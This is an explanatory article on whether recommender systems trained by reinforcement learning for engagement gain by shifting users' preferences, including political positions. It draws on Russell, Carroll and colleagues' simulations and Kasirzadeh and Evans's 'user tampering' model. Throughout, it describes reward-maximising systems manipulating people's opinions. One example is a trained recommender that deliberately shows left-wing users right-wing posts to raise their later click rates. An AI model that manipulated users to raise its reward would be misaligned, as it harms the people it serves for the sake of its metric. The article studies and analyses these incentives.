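# Reinforcement learning for user engagement and the concentration of users' preferences, including political positions

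## What does it mean to train a system on engagement, and what is a region of preference space?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (posts, videos, articles, products) a user sees, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X each use one for their feeds. Most of these systems are designed to increase engagement, meaning user behaviour that a platform can measure and counts as success, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Some companies also train recommenders by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Such a system may collect more reward by changing what its users want than by giving them what they already want. It might also draw many users towards the same narrow set of preferences, some of which could be political.

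### How a recommender picks items

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, rough computation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a set of candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate for this user at this moment. A final pass reorders the list for other purposes, such as avoiding five videos in a row from the same channel.

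Recommendation systems use engagement at the scoring stage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the word for any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. He explains that such scores are popular because a company may want contented users and advertising revenue next year, but has no good way to trace either back to a single post. For every post it shows, however, the company can see immediately whether the user clicked. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It now ranks them by expected watch time, which is zero if the user never clicks.

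Many platforms add several signals together. X's published description of its For You feed defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry. In practice, such a score can differ from what people want to see. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

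Nothing so far requires reinforcement learning. A system can predict engagement for each candidate, sort the list and stop there.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning treats the whole series of recommendations as one problem. In *xMTF* (2025), a paper on video recommendation, a session begins when the user opens the app. The system shows some items, and the user watches, reacts, and then asks for more or leaves. Researchers describe this loop as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends on the current situation and choice.

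The state is what the system has on record about the user, such as the items they have already watched. The action is what the system chooses to do. In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), an action is recommending an item, while in *xMTF* it is choosing a set of parameters for combining separate predictions into one ranking score. The reward comes from the user's response, such as a like or minutes of viewing. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

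"Total" needs a definition, because a click today and a click next week need not count the same. The usual sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 which, as *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) puts it, balances immediate against long-term reward. With γ = 0 everything after the first term vanishes and the system is myopic: it picks whatever earns most right now. With γ near 1 it is long-horizon, and will accept a poor response today for better ones later.

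A system can follow either of two plans for the same user over three steps. Plan A yields rewards of 5, 5 and 5, and Plan B yields 3, 6 and 8. A myopic system counts only the first reward, so it chooses A, by 5 to 3. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 for A and 3 + 5.4 + 6.48 = 14.88 for B, so the long-horizon system chooses B. The two plans tie at γ = 2/3. The total doesn't show why B's later rewards are higher. The user may have discovered a channel that he was always going to like, or his tastes may have changed.

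A system with a high discount factor γ does not necessarily consider effects months away. In *xMTF*, the sum of rewards runs until the user leaves the app. If the reward covers only what happens in that session, it does not capture a slow change in political outlook. Rewarding the system when the user returns the next day extends the horizon.

### Preferences as points in a space

Detecting a change in users' preferences requires a way to represent them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u (a vector) and each item as a list x of the same length. The value of engaging with an item is u·x, which is calculated by multiplying each number in u by the number in the same position in x and adding the results.

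In this example, the first number represents politics, from −5 (left) to 5 (right), and the second represents interest in cooking, from 0 to 5. A user at u = (2, 3) leans mildly right and likes to cook. A right-wing editorial at x = (1, 0) yields 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. A left-wing editorial at (−1, 0) yields −2, which we can interpret as the user hiding the post. A recipe at (0, 1) yields 3, so the recommender shows the recipe. If the same user later moves to (4, 3), the recipe still yields 3 but the right-wing editorial yields 4, so the recommender shows the editorial.

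Preference space is the set of all positions a user could occupy, which in this example is a rectangle. A region is a patch of neighbouring positions. Without the cooking dimension, the rectangle becomes a line, the left-right political scale. A region is then an interval such as 2 to 3, and u·x is the product of two numbers.

On that line, users with stronger opinions engage more with content that matches their views. The right-wing editorial yields an engagement of 1 from a user at 1, 4 from a user at 4, and 0 from a user at 0. This follows from the formula, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that people behave this way. Another version of the model avoids the assumption by giving every vector the same length, so that only its direction matters. Carroll and colleagues, for example, place their simulated users by an angle in degrees. Two directions can be close together, but there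 is no middle direction to be far from, so a simulation built this way can show users gathering in one place without showing that the place is extreme.

Narayanan describes real platforms that place users and posts in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, which software works out from behavioural records. The software does not label these dimensions. If political leaning helps explain who clicks on what, some direction in that space will probably correlate with it, whether or not any engineer intended this.

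Carroll and colleagues use "preference" to mean the hidden quantity behind a user's behaviour at a given moment, and they list this among the limits of their work. A user whose political number rises from 2 to 4 has become more likely to pick right-wing items, but he may vote exactly as before, since some people watch the other side's speeches to be annoyed by them.

### Four different things that can happen to a population

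After their simulation ended with users concentrated in one region of preference space, they asked what that would mean if the preference were "a political axis". This concern is easily confused with other concerns about politics online. Concentration means that many users end up in one small region, wherever it lies. Extremity is a user's distance from the middle of the scale. Ideological polarisation is a population splitting into distant camps. Affective polarisation is people coming to dislike the other camp more, whether or not their own positions change.

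An example with ten users on a scale from −5 (left) to 5 (right) is enough to distinguish these. The users start at 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the group leans right. Each user also rates supporters of the party they oppose from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the average rating is 50. In the table, "most users within one point" is the largest number of users in any one-point stretch of the scale. The gap is the average position of the five rightmost users minus that of the five leftmost.

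| What happens | Positions afterwards | Most users within one point | Average distance from middle | Gap between halves | Average rating of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Concentration | all ten at 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 50 |
| Extremity | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Ideological polarisation | −3, −2, −2, −2, −1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50 |
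| Affective polarisation | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20 |

In the extremity row, every user moves one point to the right, so users are further from the middle on average, but the distances between them stay the same. In the ideological row, no user is further out than 3, but the users have split into two groups. In the last row, no user has moved.

Concentration even works against ideological polarisation if it includes the whole population, because ten people at one point cannot form two camps. But a system could also gather different users in different places. If five people were at −4 and five at 4, the population would be polarised and extreme, and each half would be concentrated. We can therefore infer little about the other three from a finding about one of the four until we know which users moved and where they went.

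### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the worry well known with an argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). For an algorithm that maximises clicks, he writes, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on (quoted in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*). A predictable user is easier to supply with items they will click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. The algorithm learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to raise its reward.

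The book presents this as a description of what social media algorithms do. Russell has since been more careful about the grounds for it. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says that algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that researchers can't get access to the platforms' own data. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis with three parts, any of which could be false while the others are true.

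The first part is influence, meaning that what a recommender shows people must change what they later want. In the interview, Russell argues that nudging someone hundreds of times a day could move them a long way. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, cite earlier research in which changes to displayed content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Experiments on real users are directly relevant and need their own section.

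The second part of the argument concerns predictability and contains two claims. The first, that a platform earns more from predictable users, is nearly right, but a user who reliably ignores everything is predictable and earns it nothing. The platform earns more from users who are very likely to click on something it can show them. The second claim, that extreme users are the predictable ones, is much less secure. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) bases it on "common sense". In his book, he allows that die-hard centrists may reliably click on some articles, though he finds it hard to imagine what those would be. A devoted cook who opens nine out of ten recipes is worth as much to a system that maximises clicks as a partisan who opens nine out of ten attacks on the other party. The argument therefore applies to politics only if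 partisans are easier to produce than cooks, or more profitable.

In the testimony, Russell expects "greater polarization" but does not say which kind. If the predictable users sit at both ends of the scale and the system pushes each person towards the nearer end, the result is ideological polarisation. If they sit at one end or in the centre, the same incentive produces concentration. The argument does not by itself lead to affective polarisation, which would also require a link between a person's position and their feelings about opponents.

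The third part is a learner that finds the strategy. Even if changing users would increase engagement, training has to detect the increase. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) doubted that the algorithms of the time could do this. The gain from making a user slightly more predictable might be too small to distinguish from noise, or trivial compared with the gain from serving the user's current tastes. Narayanan's figures give some idea of the noise. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

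A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds. People already click on it, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. If they become more radical as a result, that is a by-product, and the algorithm need not have learned anything from it, so even a myopic system could behave this way. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter proposed giving the algorithm a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that leaves the people who do click more polarised. A system that maximises only the next click would always choose the first. One that has learned Russell's strategy would sometimes choose the second, provided that the polarised users later clicked enough to make up for the lost clicks. The commenter did not know whether any natural example of the second kind of item exists.

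## Why would a system that maximises engagement gain by changing what users want?

In the test that reallyeli proposed, an algorithm can get more clicks later by changing a user's views, but it gets fewer clicks now. A system that maximises total engagement will change the user's views whenever the later gain outweighs the earlier loss. This depends on how the system scores a change in the user, and on whether some preferences lead to more engagement than others.

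### Satisfying a preference and replacing it score the same

The user at (2, 3) from the earlier example leans mildly right and likes to cook. One system shows him recipes and gets an engagement of 3 per item. Another system has, over some months, moved him to (3, 1), so he now follows politics more closely and has lost most of his interest in cooking. It shows him right-wing editorials and also gets 3 per item. Engagement alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two systems.

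Carroll and colleagues call the standard metrics "preference-change-agnostic" because they assign no value, good or bad, to changes in a user's preferences. A system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged. This kind of objective is unpenalised, meaning that it counts only engagement.

A later paper with some of the same authors explains where the gap comes from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Write θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on for his preferences at successive steps, x₀, x₁, x₂ for the items, and R for the engagement that results. Without discounting, the system maximises

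R(x₀; θ₀) + R(x₁; θ₁) + R(x₂; θ₂) + …

A system that maximises engagement can increase a user's total engagement by finding items that better match their current preferences, or by changing those preferences to suit the items available.

Their example is an imaginary user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees lowers the system's score by 100 points but also turns him into a believer, and each later one raises the score by 100. The total is zero after two items and positive after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to convert him, even though he would have rejected every one of those recommendations when he first opened the app.

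The numbers in the example are invented, and few people change their minds after one item, so it shows only that the objective permits this outcome. An objective with no penalty for changing users' preferences does not necessarily favour changing them. If every preference yielded the same engagement, changing a user's preferences would gain nothing, and any clicks lost in the process would reduce total engagement.

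### Where extra engagement could come from

One possible reason, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. Suppose a site carries 40 videos about lute-making and 40,000 about football. A lute enthusiast who watches ten videos a day runs out in four days, while a football fan has enough for more than ten years, so the system would gain by getting the lute enthusiast interested in football. In politics, the system would gain by moving users towards whichever position has the most posts, which could be that of the centre, the governing party or one prolific faction.

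They also suggest that people with strong preferences engage more than people with neutral ones, an assumption built into the formula u·x. This effect favours preferences at the ends of the scale, whereas the effect of supply need not.

Predictability can raise engagement even if supply and strength stay the same. On a site where half the posts are about immigration, two users might each click half of all posts picked at random. One clicks every post about immigration and ignores the rest. The other clicks according to her mood, which the platform cannot observe. The system can soon get the first user to click every post it shows, but the second will still click only about half. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that more emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. In an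 example from *REALab* (2020), a paper on simulating such problems, an automated assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games may receive higher ratings because his preferences have become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy.

These are suggestions and illustrations, not measurements from a platform, and they can conflict. If most posts are moderate but partisans click more eagerly, a system could gain by moving users toward the middle, where it has more posts to show them, or toward partisan positions, where they would click more eagerly. Which shift would increase engagement more depends on the relative size of the two effects.

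### A worked example

A small model with invented probabilities can show when a system gains more clicks overall by accepting fewer at first to change what a user wants. At each step, the system recommends either a moderate or a partisan item to one user, who starts as a moderate. While he is moderate, he clicks moderate items with probability m = 0.5 and partisan items with probability p = 0.3. Each partisan item he is shown has a probability q = 0.2 of permanently making him a partisan, whether or not he clicks it. Once he is a partisan, he clicks partisan items with probability h = 0.8.

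If the system always shows moderate items, it earns m at every step, for a discounted total of m/(1 − γ). With m = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the total is 0.5/0.1 = 5.0.

Now let V be the total from showing this user partisan items from the start. The first item earns p. With probability q the user then converts, and all the later steps together are worth h/(1 − γ). With probability 1 − q he stays as he was, and the system is back where it began. So

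V = p + γ[qh/(1 − γ) + (1 − q)V]

and solving for V gives

V = [p + γqh/(1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − q)] = (0.3 + 1.44)/0.28 ≈ 6.2.

Changing the user's preferences has a higher expected return than serving his current ones (6.2 against 5.0), but it produces fewer clicks at first. The expected clicks are 0.3 on the first item, 0.4 on the second and 0.48 on the third, and they first exceed the moderate item's 0.5 on the fourth. A myopic system (γ = 0) compares only 0.3 with 0.5, so it shows the moderate item.

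The point at which the better plan changes follows from the value of a single partisan item. It costs c = m − p = 0.2 of a click now. In return it gives a chance q of gaining an extra h − m = 0.3 of a click at every later step, and those extra clicks together are worth γ(h − m)/(1 − γ). The item pays for itself when

qγ(h − m)/(1 − γ) > c.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives

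γ > c/(c + q(h − m)) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.06) ≈ 0.77.

It is easier to picture this as a number of steps. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still make a real difference to the total. At γ = 0.9 it is ten steps. The condition becomes

1/(1 − γ) > 1 + c/(q(h − m)),

or about 4.3 steps here. The same figure holds for a session of fixed length with no discounting, provided that the system can tell when the user has converted. Opening with a partisan item then pays in a session of five items but not in one of four.

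A 20% chance of conversion from one item is absurdly high. The table lowers it and leaves the other numbers alone.

| Chance of conversion per item (q) | Discount factor must exceed | Effective horizon must exceed | The same at 100 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 4.3 items | 0.04 days (about an hour) |
| 0.02 | 0.971 | 34 items | 0.3 days |
| 0.002 | 0.997 | 334 items | 3.3 days |
| 0.0001 | 0.99985 | about 6,700 items | 67 days |

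With a conversion chance of one in ten thousand, then, the system has to take account of about 6,700 future items, which would take a heavy user months to get through. The incentive can still exist when influence is weak, because the required horizon also depends on the cost, c. If the user clicks partisan items almost as often as moderate ones, say p = 0.49, then c falls to 0.01 and the required horizon drops to 334 items.

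The system has no incentive to convert users if h is no greater than m. Partisans then click no more than moderates do, so conversion brings no later gain to make up for the clicks lost in achieving it, however high the discount factor. If p is greater than m, showing partisan items loses no clicks, so even a myopic system shows them, and any conversion is a by-product.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for models in which a user can change once, in a predictable way, and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user. In the worked example, this condition is that h exceeds m. The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be, which may determine whether the result applies in practice.

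A longer horizon can also protect users. The same paper describes clickbait, which gets a click today but erodes trust in later recommendations. Suppose that a misleading headline gets a click with probability 0.7, and that each one shown has a 0.2 chance of leaving the user disillusioned, after which they click anything with probability 0.2. Honest items still get a click with probability 0.5 from other users. A system shows the clickbait if γ is below 0.77 and the honest items if it is above. This is the same threshold as before, but with the directions reversed. Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to look further ahead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards aimed at long-term engagement and retention.

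### One destination or several

So far the example has one user and one kind of partisan. Adding a second kind shows how preferences can become concentrated across users. Suppose right-wing partisans click matching items with probability 0.8 and left-wing partisans with probability 0.7, perhaps because the site carries more right-wing posts, and the other numbers are the same for both sides. At γ = 0.9, converting a moderate user to the right is worth 6.2 and converting the same user to the left is worth 5.6, so the system does best by converting every such user to the right.

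A user who already leans left may be easier to move left. If each left-wing item converts her with probability 0.5, moving her left is worth 6.3, slightly more than the 6.2 from moving her right, and the population splits. At γ = 0.99, moving her right is again worth more, at about 78 compared with about 69 for left. With a longer horizon, engagement after conversion matters more relative to the time conversion takes, so users with different starting points end up in the same position.

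This result rests on the generous assumptions that anyone can become a right-wing partisan and that all such partisans click equally often. If left-leaning users would never become right-wing partisans, or would click less after doing so, the same incentive could split users into two camps.

### What the example leaves out

A partisan item may drive a moderate user off the site for good, and the system then loses all his future clicks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying to convert him no longer increases expected discounted clicks once the chance that he leaves exceeds about 7.6% per item. Above 12%, the expected loss from departures is greater than the expected gain from conversions at any horizon.

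Converted users may also return to their old views. At γ = 0.9, the system gains from conversion only if the chance of this at each step is below about 19%, and above 30% it does not gain at any γ. The limit is much stricter when influence is slow. With q = 0.0001, even a system with an unlimited horizon gains only if the new preference lasts for more than about 6,700 items on average.

The user in the example is also passive, but real people may notice that a feed is changing their preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations so that their preferences do not change substantially. This would lower both the chance of converting the user and the number of clicks the system gets in the meantime.

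### The path through the user's opinions

Nobody knows q or h for a real platform, but we can still ask whether changing the user could raise the reward by any route. Everitt, Carey and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for its objective (the utility), and the rest for other facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first may affect the second.

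In the paper's diagram of content recommendation, arrows run from the recommended posts to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to clicks. The system might therefore get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, and it can influence them through the posts it recommends. The paper's term for this combination is an "instrumental control incentive". The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no such incentive to control them because its recommendations come too late to change them.

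The formal definition uses a thought experiment in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. If this changes expected utility for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In the worked example, the second of two partisan items gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 clicks on average. If the user saw the same two items but held the opinions he would have had after a moderate first item, he would not have converted, and the second item would get 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is the part of the reward that comes from changing his opinions.

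Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Here "allows" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. The worked example has the same diagram whether h is 0.8 or 0.5, but converting the user gains nothing when h is 0.5. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore warn in a companion paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, that a diagram can show that such a goal is absent but never that it is present. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is.

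*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the method to recommenders that act over many steps. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A model of what happens next therefore needs a hidden variable for the opinions missing from the records.

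A recommendation can lead to a reward in two ways. The intended way is that the system recommends something the user likes, records the click and receives the reward. The other is that today's recommendation changes the user's hidden opinions, which makes him more likely to click on a later recommendation and so produce a reward. The system need not represent opinions for this to happen, since training by trial and error can favour a sequence of recommendations that tends to be followed by more clicks.

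### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term user tampering for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They call tampering *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions, which requires that its recommendations can change those opinions and that the change would increase its expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences.

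In the worked example at γ = 0.9, the trained system shows partisan items. In the comparison world, where nobody converts, the best policy is to show moderate items. The system therefore exploits tampering, because its recommendations differ between the two worlds. At γ = 0.5, it shows moderate items in both worlds. Tampering is still learnable, since conversion would increase later clicks, but the system does not exploit it because those clicks, once discounted, would not make up for the clicks lost while converting users.

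A system may also fail to act on an incentive to change users' preferences because training has to find a sequence of items that works and distinguish its benefit from noise. This is hard when one item in ten thousand makes the difference. A system trained on sessions of 20 items cannot carry out a plan that takes 200. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that learnability is necessary for tampering but not sufficient. They still expect an advanced learner to tamper where doing so increases its reward, and a simple learner did so in their simulation.

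Their comparison distinguishes changing users' preferences as a strategy from changing them as a side effect. Suppose partisan items are more popular from the start, with p = 0.6 against m = 0.5. The system shows them in both worlds, so it does not exploit tampering, even though its users become partisans. This is reallyeli's explanation of extreme content, and the result may be as bad for users as tampering.

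The definition also covers some behaviour that few people would call manipulation. In the clickbait example, a long-horizon system avoids misleading headlines only because they would make the user trust its later recommendations less. If a loss of trust counts as a change in the user's hidden opinions, the system meets the definition even though its behaviour doesn't harm the user. The test detects whether influence on the user changes what a system does, so deciding whether that influence is objectionable requires a separate judgement. The test is also difficult to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can train a second recommender on real people whose preferences are unaffected by what they see.

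### Why this is not tampering with the reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues take roughly the view that a system which changes its users is interfering with its own reward. They note the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. They count this as a present-day case of tampering with the reward process if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content.

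Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the reward function itself does not change. It is a rule that turns recorded events into numbers, such as one point for a click and none otherwise. Reward-function tampering would mean altering that rule. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that earns points for moving diamonds, but can step on a tile that makes rocks count as well. A recommender would do the equivalent if it rewrote its code so that an ignored post earned a point.

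In the worked example, a click is worth one point before and after the conversion, but the probability of a click on a partisan item rises from 0.3 to 0.8. In a Markov decision process, the transition function gives the probability of each next state, and here the next state includes whether the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat the user as part of the environment and call the problem transition tampering.

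The classification affects which remedies can work. Several designs for preventing reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity carries no information about what will happen next. A user's opinions do carry such information, and a recommender that could learn nothing from past responses would be useless, so Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that those designs do not transfer. Rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences might transfer, but someone would have to keep that model up to date as people change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

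How clear the distinction is depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that one can identify reward-function tampering only after deciding which part of the environment counts as the reward function. If a platform rewards clicks, the reward function is in its software and does not include the user. If it rewards the satisfaction users report, their own judgement determines part of the score, and changing that judgement looks much more like changing the reward function.

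## What happened when such systems were trained on simulated users?

Even if a system would gain by changing its users, it may never learn how to during training. Researchers have tested this on simulated users, partly because deliberately shifting real people's opinions raises ethical problems and partly because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. In a simulation, researchers can see each user's preferences at any moment. But they also write the rules for how users choose and change, and the results depend heavily on those rules.

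### Users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues represent each user's preference as a direction on a circle. Each item also has a direction, and the available items are spread evenly around the circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. This is the formula u·x again, with every vector of length 1.

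At each step, the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content, each centred on a different direction. The user must then pick an item from the mix. Her chance of picking any particular item is proportional to

(share of the item in the mix) × e^(β × value of the item).

This is a logit rule, a standard model of partly random choices. At β = 0 the user picks at random from the mix, and as β rises she more reliably picks items close to her own preference.

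Her preferences can then change. She first expects today's most common content to become even more common in future feeds. If the mix were 60% football and 40% cooking, she would expect 77% football from then on, because the simulation cubes each share and rescales the results. She then tends to move towards preferences that would let her enjoy the feed she expects, so a user who prefers cooking but expects a lot of football becomes somewhat more likely to develop a taste for football. The rule for this change adapts an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose their own preferences. It scores each possible new set of preferences by the engagement it would bring, with a weight of 0.9 on the value of that engagement under her current preferences and 0.1 on its value under the new ones.

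The incentive comes from one more rule, which makes users' consistency vary around the circle. Consistency has a low peak at 80°, where β is 1, and a high peak at 270°, where β is 4. When two items are equally common, and one matches the user's preference exactly while the other is its opposite, a user at 80° picks the matching item about 7 times as often as the opposite one, compared with about 3,000 times as often for a user at 270°.

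Engagement depends on where a user's preference lies. Under the choice rule, a user at 80° who sees an even mix of everything picks items worth about 0.45 on average, while a user at 270° picks items worth about 0.86. Centring the mix on each user's own preference narrows the gap to about 0.74 against 0.89. The system still gets more engagement from a user at 270° than from other users, however well it serves them.

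### Where the users went

The simulated users started at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, much closer to the weak peak at 80° than to the strong one at 270°. Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders on them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. One was myopic (γ = 0), and the other had γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Both had an unpenalised objective. For comparison, a third recommender showed content at random.

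Under the random recommender, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°, the nearer peak. The long-horizon recommender moved them the other way and concentrated them around 270°. The myopic recommender also pushed users towards 270°, but much less strongly, and only as a by-product, since it did not plan ahead.

The paper scores each recommender by total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. It then rescores the same items using the preferences the user had at the start, and again using those she would have developed under the random recommender.

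| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic (γ = 0) | Long-horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system scores about 31% higher than the myopic system by the usual metric, but lower by users' initial preferences, which give it a total of −0.08. A negative score means that the items pointed away from those preferences more than towards them. For example, an item at 270° scores 1 for a user whose preferences have moved to 270°, but −0.77 by her initial preferences at 130°. The total is close to zero probably because items early in a run still suited users' initial preferences and offset the later ones. The score based on preferences under the random recommender is lower because those preferences drifted towards 80°,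 where an item at 270° scores −0.98.

The simulation contains no politics, so the answer to the paper's question ("what if the preference type were a political axis?") depends on whether people at some political position choose much more consistently than everyone else, as simulated users at 270° do. If they did, and a feed could bring others to that position, the same incentive would exist. Extreme positions would have this property if Russell is right that people with extreme views are more predictable, but the simulation assumes the difference in predictability and does not test whether politics creates one.

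### How much of the result was built in

Carroll and colleagues say they made consistency vary in order to demonstrate the incentive. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system "would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences", and that not all real settings will have that property. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how often engagement-maximising systems shift their users' preferences. It does show that a standard algorithm can find a strategy for doing so when one exists, even if the strategy takes users away from the position they would otherwise have approached.

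The starting positions also limit what we can conclude about concentration. The users were made similar from the beginning so that the results would be easier to interpret, and the system moved them together to a distant place. We can't tell from this whether it would also gather people who started on opposite sides of the circle. That matters a great deal for politics, where the population starts out divided.

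Several features of the simulation also made the strategy easier to learn than it would be on a real platform. The users had to pick an item at every step, whereas real users ignore most of what they see. The recommender's reward was the expected engagement at each step, which removes much of the randomness in individual choices. To speed up training, the researchers also gave the recommender the best possible statistical estimates of each user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under a random recommender. These estimates make the optimal policy easier to find, though the researchers note that they don't change which policy is optimal. Training took less than half an hour on a laptop. The result doesn't settle zdgroff's doubt about noise, because in this simulation the noise was low and the gain was large.

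### A recommender with left, centrist and right-wing sources

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, first released in 2021, is explicitly political and gives the recommender less information about users. In each session, the recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click. It tracks only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of those the user has clicked, not the user's opinions.

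The users are of five types, which differ in how likely they are to click a post from each source at the start of a session.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These probabilities change only when a left-wing user sees a right-wing post or a right-wing user sees a left-wing post. The user's chance of clicking future posts from their own side is then multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Centrists' probabilities stay the same whatever the system shows them. The researchers capped every probability at 75%, because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click every post from their own side.

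Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1, a figure invented for illustration. Showing her one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average, but raises her later click rate on left-wing posts from 0.40 to 0.44. The system recovers the loss if it then shows her at least eight left-wing posts. Seven right-wing posts in a row would raise her click rate on left-wing posts to the cap of 0.75. Over a session of 30 posts, she would then click about 18 times on average (7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75), compared with 12 if the system showed her only left-wing posts.

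Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects its estimates by trial and error. They set γ to 0.999, so the last post in a session counts almost as much as the first. They then ran 10,000 sessions with each type of user to see what the system had learned.

When the user was left-wing, the session had three phases. For roughly the first quarter, the system mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's responses revealed her type. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which she was now more likely to click. The pattern was the same for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Centrists got posts that matched their initial preferences, because the system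 could not gain by showing them anything else.

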